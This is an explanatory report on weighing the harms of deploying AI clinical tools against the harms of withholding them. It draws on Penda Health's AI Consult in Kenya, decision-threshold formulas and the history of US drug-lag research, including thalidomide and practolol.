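# Weighing the harms of deploying AI against the harms of withholding it in underserved settings

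## Two ways a decision about AI can go wrong

People who control access to an AI system have to decide whether to allow it before they know how well it will work. They can hurt people either by allowing a harmful system or by keeping out one that would have helped. Drug regulators have faced both errors for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the harm each one causes. With AI, the decision is especially difficult where the alternative is poor care or no care.

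Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a supervised year as interns, deliver most of Kenya's primary care, often with no doctor to consult. Suppose a mother brings a feverish child to a clinical officer in Nairobi. The officer types the complaint, her notes and then the diagnosis into an electronic record. Each time she leaves one of these fields, a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) processes what she has written so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow comes with a bell that she may ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before going on. It might warn that the antibiotic looks unnecessary, but she can still prescribe it.

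Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built this tool and calls it AI Consult. Penda built it on OpenAI's model GPT-4o and put a summary of clinical guidelines into the model's instructions (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

Somebody has to decide whether the officer gets it. That person chooses a row of this table without knowing the column:

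| | The system is beneficial | The system is unsafe or ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Patients get better care | False-positive harm (Type I error) |
| Withheld or delayed | False-negative harm (Type II error) | Patients avoid the harm |

False-positive harm results from deploying an unsafe or ineffective system. In the clinic, the tool might lead officers to withhold antibiotics that children need. False-negative harm results from withholding or delaying a beneficial system, as when a child goes home with the wrong drug and a red alert would have caught the mistake. The Type I and Type II labels come from statistics. A test of a treatment starts from the assumption that the treatment does nothing. A Type I error is rejecting that assumption when it is true, and a Type II error is keeping it when it is false. Writers on drug regulation applied the terms to approval decisions.

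An ineffective tool counts as harmful, like an unsafe one, because it uses up money and attention. Money is the smaller worry here, since Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, put the model's cost at four US cents per patient. A short formula uses the relative size of the two harms, from deploying and from withholding, to show how likely a benefit must be before deployment is the better choice.

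These wrong decisions are separate from the tool's mistakes on single patients. This report calls it a missed case when the tool overlooks a problem, and a false alarm when it flags one that isn't there or doesn't matter. A tool can make both kinds of mistake every day and still be worth deploying. Penda had to trade missed cases off against false alarms too. In early testing, the red alerts fired too often over gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required too drastic a change in how the clinics document a visit, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

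### Who can withhold a system

A gatekeeper is anyone who can permit or block use. The obvious example is the regulator, which can refuse to authorise a product or ask for evidence that the maker cannot supply. OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, objects to the US Food and Drug Administration's usual method of reviewing devices one disease at a time. It argues in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that this method could require the maker of a general-purpose system to produce data on every possible disease. The regulator played no part in the case of AI Consult, because Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which oversees medical devices, decided that the product fell outside its scope.

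Korom and colleagues did need approval from other public bodies: the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee. They also needed a national research licence. Penda's one clinic in neighbouring Kiambu County stayed out of the study because the researchers had sought approval only for Nairobi. It joined the later trial, when Kiambu gave its own authorisation.

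But these bodies were approving research. Penda's leadership decided to roll out the tool, relying largely on an internal audit and on the fact that clinicians kept the final say. The audit covered 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version. Penda's quality team could assess 99 of them and found no unsafe responses. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so if clinicians had used the tool every time, unsafe responses in thirty visits a day would have been hard to rule out. Penda did keep monitoring, and gave the new version to only half of its clinicians at first.

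Donors can withhold an AI tool by not funding it. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, which might not have happened without a funder of that size. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) recommends that funders hold AI projects to their normal evidence standards and not favour them for novelty. This is sensible protection against false-positive harm. But a donor who requires evidence before funding even the study that would produce it can keep a useful tool out of use indefinitely without ever refusing it.

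The developer's decisions come before everyone else's. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so Penda uses the model through OpenAI's commercial service and under its terms. A developer can change those terms or restrict who gets access to a model in the first place.

The officer can also ignore the tool, and a patient whose clinician dismisses a correct alert is no better off than if the ministry had banned it. In the first version of AI Consult, she had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later, and that they tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. The second version runs automatically, but this didn't solve the problem at first. During the first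 month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues whose alerts Penda had hidden for comparison, and Penda had to bring in coaching and peer champions.

### Use without permission

Banning an AI tool also doesn't reliably stop people from using AI. If the ministry banned AI Consult, the officer would still have a phone, and the child's mother might too. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Lagos in March 2024, doctors, nurses and community health workers used the free version of ChatGPT on their own devices and accounts to answer common patient questions. Researchers had asked them to, but the study shows how easily health workers could do the same without being asked.

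Clinicians elsewhere use AI without being asked to. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners in January 2025. A quarter reported using generative AI in clinical practice, some of them to suggest diagnoses. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it and 85% said their employer had not encouraged it, so most of them had no decision to obey or defy. The Swedish physicians in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* used unauthorised tools mainly because their organisations offered no approved ones, which suggests that withholding an official tool can lead people to use unofficial ones. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, attribute the problem to physicians taking up these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them.

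Patients have even less reason to wait. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a third of American adults asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, and a fifth of those users gave cost or lack of access as a major reason. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* surveyed nearly 13,000 people in 21 Arab countries in 2024. Of these, 26% had used chatbots for health, over half of them for self-medication. The respondents were mostly young, urban and university-educated, so the figure for the whole population is probably lower.

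There is much less evidence for the poorest countries. *Access before literacy* cites a recent review of research on AI and health information that contained a single African study, of Nigerian university students recruited online. Conversation logs add a little evidence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on around 180,000 ChatGPT logs from four countries of the Global South and describes free chatbots as informal "digital doctors" for people facing crowded hospitals and high fees. But logs include only people who are online. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13% of people live beyond any mobile broadband signal and another 60% have coverage but don't use it, according to a post on the blog Under Development, which leaves roughly a quarter who use mobile broadband. For the poorest fifth of the region, the cheapest internet-enabled device costs about a month's income.

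The connected quarter gets uneven advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with simulated patients in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful drugs in 23 of 27 trials (85%), including 16 where it had the diagnosis right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to today's rate. But unlike with AI Consult, a mother using a public chatbot alone still has no clinician to check the advice before she acts on it for her child, and no clinic monitors the answers for harm. If a gatekeeper refuses a supervised tool, some people will probably turn to an unsupervised one, though how many is unclear.

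### What people would get otherwise

The baseline is what people would get if the AI system were not deployed, including this informal use of chatbots. In the table, "beneficial" only means better than this baseline.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the officer makes a serious mistake in 8 out of 100 visits when she uses AI Consult. If she would make 10 without it, the tool prevents two mistakes. If the clinic would otherwise have hired a doctor who makes 5, the tool adds three. If she has been checking her hard cases with a public chatbot and already makes only 7, switching to the official tool adds one. The software is the same in all three cases, so a gatekeeper can't tell from a list of its errors, however long, which column of the table applies.

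Real baselines also differ between clinics in the same city. Penda introduced simple decision-tree reminders in 2019, alongside other efforts to improve quality, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%. When Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult against that higher baseline in a randomised trial at Penda, they found no significant drop in treatment failure. They think the high standard of existing care may have left little room for improvement and that the tool could do more in weaker clinics. That is plausible, although weaker clinics may also lack the staff and equipment to act on the advice.

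The case for AI usually starts with underserved settings, meaning places or groups with too few professionals, services or institutions to meet ordinary needs. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A large share of patients in underserved settings already receive some care, so an AI tool for them has to be better than that care, not just better than nothing. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths amenable to healthcare (those that good care could have averted once the person fell ill) occur among people who had already reached the health system. The figure comes from *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018), which estimated 8.6 million such deaths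 in 137 countries in 2016 and attributed 5.0 million (58%) to poor-quality care and 3.6 million to people not using care.

Kruk and colleagues estimated these deaths rather than counting them individually. They compared death rates from each of 61 conditions in poorer countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems, after removing deaths that public health measures could have prevented. They then used household surveys to estimate how many of the sick had sought care, and assumed that with good care these patients would have died no more often than patients in the rich countries. Some of the surveys dated from 2002–03, and the researchers used a statistical model to fill in values for countries without data. "Reached the health system" is also a loose description. For chronic diseases such as diabetes, it meant a visit to a health facility in the past year, and the researchers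 treated any later failure to keep the patient in care as the system's fault.

The broad result holds up better than this might suggest. Under each of the alternative assumptions Kruk and colleagues tried, poor care accounted for more deaths than absent care, with 57% to 66% of the total. The share varied more by region. It was 64% in South Asia, 48.5% in eastern sub-Saharan Africa, which includes Kenya, and 44% in western sub-Saharan Africa. For the Nairobi officer's region, "about half" is therefore a better summary than 60%.

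So the baseline includes a lot of bad care as well as missing care, and the two need different remedies. India's Janani Suraksha Yojana programme paid women to give birth in health facilities. It raised coverage for more than 50 million women, but survival of mothers and newborns did not improve. Many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications. An AI system that mainly sends more people to clinics like these may not improve survival either.

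A tool like AI Consult can only help patients who have already come in. When existing care is bad, the tool doesn't have to be as good to improve it, but only where the care is bad because the clinician lacks knowledge or overlooks something. If an AI-assisted ultrasound shows a midwife that a pregnancy is in danger, the woman still needs a surgeon and blood for transfusion within reach. A program that checks clinicians' notes also has far more room to help with cardiovascular disease than with cancer. Kruk and colleagues estimated that poor care accounted for 84% of amenable deaths from cardiovascular disease but only 11% of those from cancer, where most of the people who died had never used the services they needed.

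## How to set the threshold for deployment

Even a gatekeeper who knows exactly what patients would get without a system can't be sure the system would improve on it. The deployment threshold is the probability of benefit above which deploying the system has a better expected outcome than withholding it, and it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the probability that the system is beneficial, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is unsafe or ineffective. Let B be the gain from deploying it if it is beneficial and H the harm from deploying it if it isn't. Both are differences from the baseline, in the same unit, such as serious mistakes per 1,000 visits. Withholding the system leaves patients at the baseline, which counts as zero. Deploying it has an expected value of

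pB − (1 − p)H

and is the better choice when this is above zero, that is, when pB > (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives the rule:

deploy when p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 0.1.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the rule assumes p is independent of B and H. A gatekeeper breaks this assumption by lowering p because a tool might cause terrible harm, then counting that harm again in H.

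In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013), Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues applied the rule to rural Burkina Faso, where most dispensaries have nurses but no doctor. They assumed that malaria drugs kill one patient in 10,000, which is probably too high, and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five who have it but only 0.14% of older patients. If only deaths are counted, a nurse should treat a child under five when the chance of malaria is above 0.3%, and an older patient when it is above 7.1%. Including the price of the drugs raised the threshold for older patients to 52.5%. When they put a lower money value on each death averted, the standard drugs weren't worth buying for older patients even if malaria was certain. The choice of what to include in H can therefore matter more than the medical facts.

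The same rule works for an AI tool. Suppose, for illustration, that a gatekeeper gives a tool a 60% chance of being beneficial (p = 0.6) and puts H at 4. In a clinic without a doctor, where care has much room to improve, B is 8. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33, which is below p, so the gatekeeper should deploy. In a well-staffed clinic, B is only 2. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, which is above p, so the gatekeeper should wait.

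This is the usual argument for deploying AI where care is worst, but it assumes that the tool does equal harm in both clinics. If nobody in the clinic without a doctor catches the tool's errors, H might be 16 there. The threshold would then be 16 / (16 + 8) = 0.67, which reverses the answer. Staff shortages tend to raise both B and H, and finding out which rises more requires measurements in the clinics concerned.

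### Error rates in drug trials

A gatekeeper usually learns about p from a trial and must then decide how strong the evidence has to be. Drug regulators conventionally allow a Type I error rate of 2.5%, meaning that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which rate would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible truth and a level of harm to each error, then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

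In their model, one group of patients in a trial gets the drug and an equally large group gets a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either only causes side effects or improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Before the trial, the two possibilities are equally likely. The regulator chooses the size of the trial and how large a difference between the groups to require.

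Leaving money aside, approving a useless drug exposes everyone with the disease to its side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them all with the disease. The trial itself can also harm patients, because its participants may be taking a useless drug and, if the drug works, each additional participant delays it for everyone else.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harms from American data on the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They used 0.07 per patient for the side effects of any drug, and the severity of the disease, which combines deaths and disability, for the harm of rejecting an effective one.

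| Disease | Severity | Optimal Type I error rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this calculation, the conventional 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The journal version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

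This calculation also gives the threshold for deployment. The optimal cut-off is the trial result at which the probability that the drug works equals H / (H + B), where H is the harm from side effects and B is the severity of the disease. This probability is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. At the pancreatic cancer cut-off, 27.9% of ineffective drugs would pass, but so would nearly all effective ones, so only about 22% of the approved drugs would be useless.

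The model's weakest assumption is that rejecting an effective drug causes harm equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, even though the drug's assumed effect is small. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the threshold would rise from 9% to 50%, and most of the case for leniency would disappear. Using one figure for the side effects of all drugs is also crude, and Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest replacing it with data from earlier trials of each drug.

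The results are also sensitive to the starting probability. Raising it from 50% to 60% increases the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial is then smaller. The model holds this probability fixed, although an easier test might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. It also assumes that a drug that turns out badly can't be withdrawn after approval.

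Somebody would also have to set these numbers for each disease, under pressure from companies with a lot to gain. Andreoletti and Teira, in *Rules Versus Standards*, argue that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two successful randomised trials, is easier to apply than case-by-case judgement and easier to protect from industry influence. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others estimate the harms, but the board would only advise, so that nobody can game the decision.

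The percentages can't be applied to AI tools, because nobody has comparable figures for the harm an AI tool does when it fails. But the analysis still gives good reason to doubt that one standard of evidence suits both a hospital full of specialists and a dispensary with one nurse.

### What waiting costs and what it teaches

A gatekeeper can often wait, or try a system and then stop. Waiting means forgoing an expected gain whenever p is above the threshold. In the clinic without a doctor, with H at 4, the expected gain from deploying is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 fewer serious mistakes per 1,000 visits. A network the size of Penda's would forgo roughly that gain for each day of waiting.

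Waiting is worth the harm it causes only if it brings information that could change the decision. Bisoffi and colleagues made the same point about malaria tests. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63% of fevers in small children, which was so far above the treatment threshold that even a negative test shouldn't have stopped the nurse from treating. For older patients the figure was 25%, and a test was useful if one ignored its cost. Similarly, a pilot study is a waste of time if the gatekeeper would make the same decision about deploying the tool whatever the pilot found.

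The threshold depends partly on how the gatekeeper can learn whether a system is harmful. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) distinguishes learning by doing, where only real use reveals harm, from "lab learning", where harm can be discovered without anyone adopting the system. Gans models a choice over two periods. If using the system in the first period shows whether it is beneficial, and the gatekeeper withdraws it if it isn't, then a beneficial system yields B twice, while a harmful one causes H only once. If both periods count equally, the expected value is 2pB − (1 − p)H, and the threshold falls to H / (H + 2B).

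If a gatekeeper would get the answer without deploying, for example from trials in another country, they can wait and still gain the second B. Deploying early then adds only the usual pB − (1 − p)H, so the threshold stays at H / (H + B).

Some losses continue after a clinic withdraws the system. The clinic may have cut the staff who used to do the work, or lost its patients' trust. This irreversible loss, L, adds to H if the system turns out to be harmful, so it raises the threshold. The table applies this to the clinic where nobody catches errors, with H = 16, B = 8 and an illustrative L of 16.

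| | Harm ends on withdrawal | Irreversible loss L |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the answer | H / (H + 2B) = 0.50 | (H + L) / (H + L + 2B) = 0.67 |
| The answer arrives anyway | H / (H + B) = 0.67 | (H + L) / (H + L + B) = 0.80 |

When p is 0.6, the gatekeeper should deploy the AI only if there is no other way to learn and the clinic can go back to how it was. Waiting and a reversible trial both keep the choice open, a benefit economists call option value. An irreversible loss destroys that value.

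Gans concludes that when adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt sooner, even for a planner who expects a loss at first, as long as the expected loss isn't too large. Gans also concludes that when adoption is irreversible, a planner who would otherwise adopt fully should hold back somewhat, and one who would otherwise refuse may want to start small.

His model makes two assumptions that don't fit clinics well. The first is that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the scale of adoption, which would mean a small trial teaches little. But a well-run trial in a few clinics can detect common harms, if not rare ones. The second is that the absence of reported harm is always evidence of safety. A clinic that doesn't follow up its patients could use a harmful tool for years without any harm being reported.

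*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends more caution because it assumes that only time, not wider use, reveals whether a new technology is dangerous. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. Some sectors that switch won't be able to switch back. The best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as time passes without one.

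In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster. Half the sectors can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it raises growth to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

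Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The second reason doesn't apply to a clinic in Nairobi, because a child who dies this year won't benefit from prosperity in 2060. The first reason depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, in their model it is better to adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

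Delaying deployment is also more useful if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In one scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A health ministry that delays a tool for a year without commissioning any study has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

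### Rare disasters and unknown probabilities

H is the average harm across all the ways a system could turn out badly. When harm is heavy-tailed, a few extreme outcomes make up most of that average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful deployments each cause a harm of 4 and the other causes a harm of 1,200. The average is about 16, which is enough to reverse the decision in the clinic without a doctor. Yet someone who studied 50 harmful deployments would have a 60% chance of missing the extreme case, and would then estimate H at 4.

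Medicine has made errors of this kind. Millions of people took the painkiller Vioxx before its maker withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. AI could produce such errors more easily, since a fault in one model can reach every clinic that uses it on the same day. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large, irreversible damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

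Sometimes nobody can put a credible number on p or H. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. One response is the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and calls for regulation even without evidence that serious harm is likely.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Banning AI Consult as a precaution would risk false-negative harm, so the principle would forbid both the ban and the tool.

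Defenders of precaution can reply by narrowing the principle to possible catastrophes. An article in Lawfare argues that when regulators can't quantify such a risk, and it considers AI a prime example, they should follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives an answer when one option could end in a far greater disaster than the other. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that such uncertainty exists and may apply to AI, but sees serious problems with trying to eliminate the worst case.

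One problem with applying maximin to a clinic tool is that the answer depends on how the gatekeeper scores outcomes. Measured from the baseline, the worst result of deploying is −H and the worst result of withholding is zero, so maximin rejects every tool that could do any harm. Minimax regret instead compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. The largest possible regret is then B for withholding and H for deploying, so the gatekeeper should deploy whenever B is larger than H. In the clinic without a doctor, where B is 8 and H is 4, minimax regret favors deploying the tool and maximin favors withholding it. Minimax regret seems fairer here because it counts false-negative harm, the harm of withholding a tool that would have helped.

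Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also bases the decision on the ratio of the two errors' expected costs. Some ratios mean a red light under a weak version of the precautionary principle, and others fall into a "wait-and-monitor" range. Regulators and companies can learn more about the ratio through sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

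A gatekeeper often needs only a rough range for p. One who knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.8 should still deploy in a clinic with a threshold of 0.33. If the threshold is 0.67, p could be above or below it, and a trial could show which.

### When the developer knows more than the gatekeeper

Developers often learn about a system's dangers before regulators do, and may have reasons to play them down. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best guaranteed result when the regulator has no idea what the developer might learn. Although this is also worst-case reasoning, it leads to a fixed fee and a hard limit on scale rather than a ban. Below that limit, the developer can expand at no extra charge.

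Below the limit, the regulator can rely on the developer to stop when the news is bad, because a developer that cares less about harm than the regulator will stop only when the regulator would have too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". If harm comes as a rare disaster, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident, which can be enough to keep it expanding when a regulator with the same information would stop.

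*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the same economists, allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time, because some side effects take years to appear however many people use a product. The best guarantee then comes from a cap on scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Both economic models assume that nobody can undo an expansion, so they fit a widely released AI model better than a tool that a clinic can switch off.

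*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to release a system at once or test it in a sandbox, and after the test decides whether to release or withdraw it. The paper favors this over taxing harmful systems because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers really expect.

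All of these policies need a regulator that can learn. In both models with a cap, the regulator should change the cap only in response to its own information, whatever the developer claims to have found. A ministry that can't collect or judge evidence would have no grounds for raising the cap, and a useful tool could stay limited to a few clinics for years.

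## What the drug lag studies found about delay and speed

Researchers have tried for fifty years to measure both errors in American drug regulation. The United States tightened its rules in 1962 and sped up its reviews thirty years later, so researchers could compare what happened before and after each change.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a tranquilliser that some women took during pregnancy. In 1961 doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects. About 10,000 babies worldwide had malformed limbs or other severe defects. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it despite pressure from the industry. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) estimates that US approval might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 children.

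The delay worked because other countries discovered the defects first. More laboratory studies might not have helped, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the defects. By the reasoning of the previous section, the FDA was right to wait because it learned of the harm without having to deploy the drug. But as Gieringer points out, the disaster might have happened in America if every other country had been equally cautious.

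Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which mainly addressed effectiveness rather than safety. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, notes that the FDA had already been responsible for the safety of new drugs for more than twenty years. The new law also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Congress had concluded that an ineffective drug could not be truly safe, according to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*. Under the 1938 act, an application had succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* explains that the new law kept a drug off the market until the agency found it safe and effective.

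The amendments did include one provision directly connected with thalidomide, which required companies to get clearance before testing a drug on people. Thousands of American doctors had given thalidomide to patients as supposed research, harming at least ten babies, and the old law had not required anyone to tell the FDA. But Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide.

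### Counting the missing drugs

The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. By their count, reported in Time's *Medicine*, the two countries introduced 180 new drugs between them in the decade beginning in 1962. Of these, 21 were available only in the United States and 77 were not authorised there. Wardell's work popularised the term "drug lag" for the time between a medicine becoming available in one country and becoming available in another.

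The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, later found the same pattern. Of the 14 important drugs it picked, 13 had reached at least one foreign country before the United States. The GAO found that patients in Switzerland could get sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, about six years before Americans could.

A list of missing drugs doesn't show how much patients lost, because some of the drugs may have been useless or dangerous. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) therefore asked whether Britain had gained or lost medically from having new drugs earlier. Wardell and Lasagna thought that, for new drugs, the losses from the American law's first decade appeared to outweigh the gains. They blamed the way the FDA applied the law more than the law itself, which they credited with better drug trials and more control over advertising. They conceded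 that nobody had enough data to measure the law's total effect.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect on consumers. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. If a patient would pay $10 for a drug that costs $4, the surplus is $6. Patients lose that surplus when a rule keeps a useful drug off the market, but they avoid wasting money when it keeps out a useless one.

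*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises Peltzman's method. Peltzman first used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments, compared with the 16 a year that did. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from sales data, then looked for savings on ineffective drugs.

Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law had prevented little waste. If patients and doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before the law, they should have learned from experience and stopped buying them. Sales of new drugs should then have held up better once the FDA was screening for effectiveness, but they didn't. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective did lose market share after their introduction and were more common before 1963, but they made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.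 Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350–450 million and the benefit at $100 million, a net loss comparable to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

Gieringer reviews the published criticism of Peltzman, who blamed the amendments for the whole decline in new drugs, although it had begun some months before they took effect and other countries had a similar decline. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman could partly answer this, because the number of new drugs fell by 54% in the United States relative to Britain. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, later attributed a 60% reduction to regulation. The rules therefore probably kept out a substantial number of drugs, though perhaps not all the ones Peltzman counted.

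A more serious objection is that sales are a poor measure of health. Worthless patent medicines once made fortunes for their sellers. Peltzman's test can detect a useless drug only if its buyers notice that it doesn't work. It would also miss the harm of a drug that relieves pain but slightly raises the risk of a heart attack, since a patient who has one would have no reason to blame the pills.

Gieringer tried to avoid these problems by counting deaths. He estimated that drugs introduced since 1950 had reduced annual mortality by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people by 1977, mainly by treating high blood pressure and so preventing strokes. If the FDA had delayed all these gains by a year, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. But he calls his figures for each disease "best guess" estimates, based partly on the opinions of medical experts. He also admits that things other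 than approval sometimes held drugs back. For example, doctors made little use of the blood pressure drugs until a public education campaign more than ten years after the first approvals.

On the other side, he listed the drug disasters reported worldwide since 1950. The three largest were thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and clioquinol, a diarrhoea medicine that caused nerve damage in about 11,000 people in Japan. Each could have harmed as many as 10,000 Americans. But the active drugs in the inhaler and the diarrhoea medicine had been on sale in the United States for years without a disaster, so a stricter approval process would probably not have caught either problem.

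### Beta-blockers and what happened to practolol

The most famous number in the debate comes from Wardell, who estimated in 1978 that practolol, one of a class of heart-protecting drugs called beta-blockers, could save 10,000 lives a year if the FDA approved it. Practolol had been on sale in Britain since 1970, but its manufacturer had already withdrawn the tablets by the time he published the estimate.

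There was good evidence that practolol saved lives. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reports a trial of 3,038 people recovering from a heart attack, in which significantly fewer died on practolol than on a placebo. Nearly all of the benefit was among patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. But the researchers had to stop the trial early because practolol was causing severe reactions in the eyes, skin and abdomen. They attributed the benefit to beta-blockers in general and recommended using a different one.

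These reactions took four years to come to light. Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament, includes an estimate that more than 250,000 people had taken practolol for at least a year. Animal tests had shown no sign of the problem, and neither had a longer animal study under way when the reports came in, even though its researchers checked the animals' eyes and skin carefully. In 1974, specialists noticed that an unusual combination of rashes and eye damage was occurring almost only in patients who had taken the drug. *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with damaged eyes, three of whom had lost much of their sight. Other patients developed scarring of the abdominal lining that could block the intestine.

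ICI, the manufacturer of practolol, sent its first warning to doctors in July 1974 and restricted the drug to hospitals a year later. The tablets left the market in 1976 (Hansard (1978)). A health minister reported 14 deaths among practolol patients, 12 of them with damage to the gut (Hansard (1976)). By mid-1980 ICI had received over 2,600 compensation claims, and about 1,300 claimants had accepted payments (Hansard (1981)). Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster of the post-thalidomide period.

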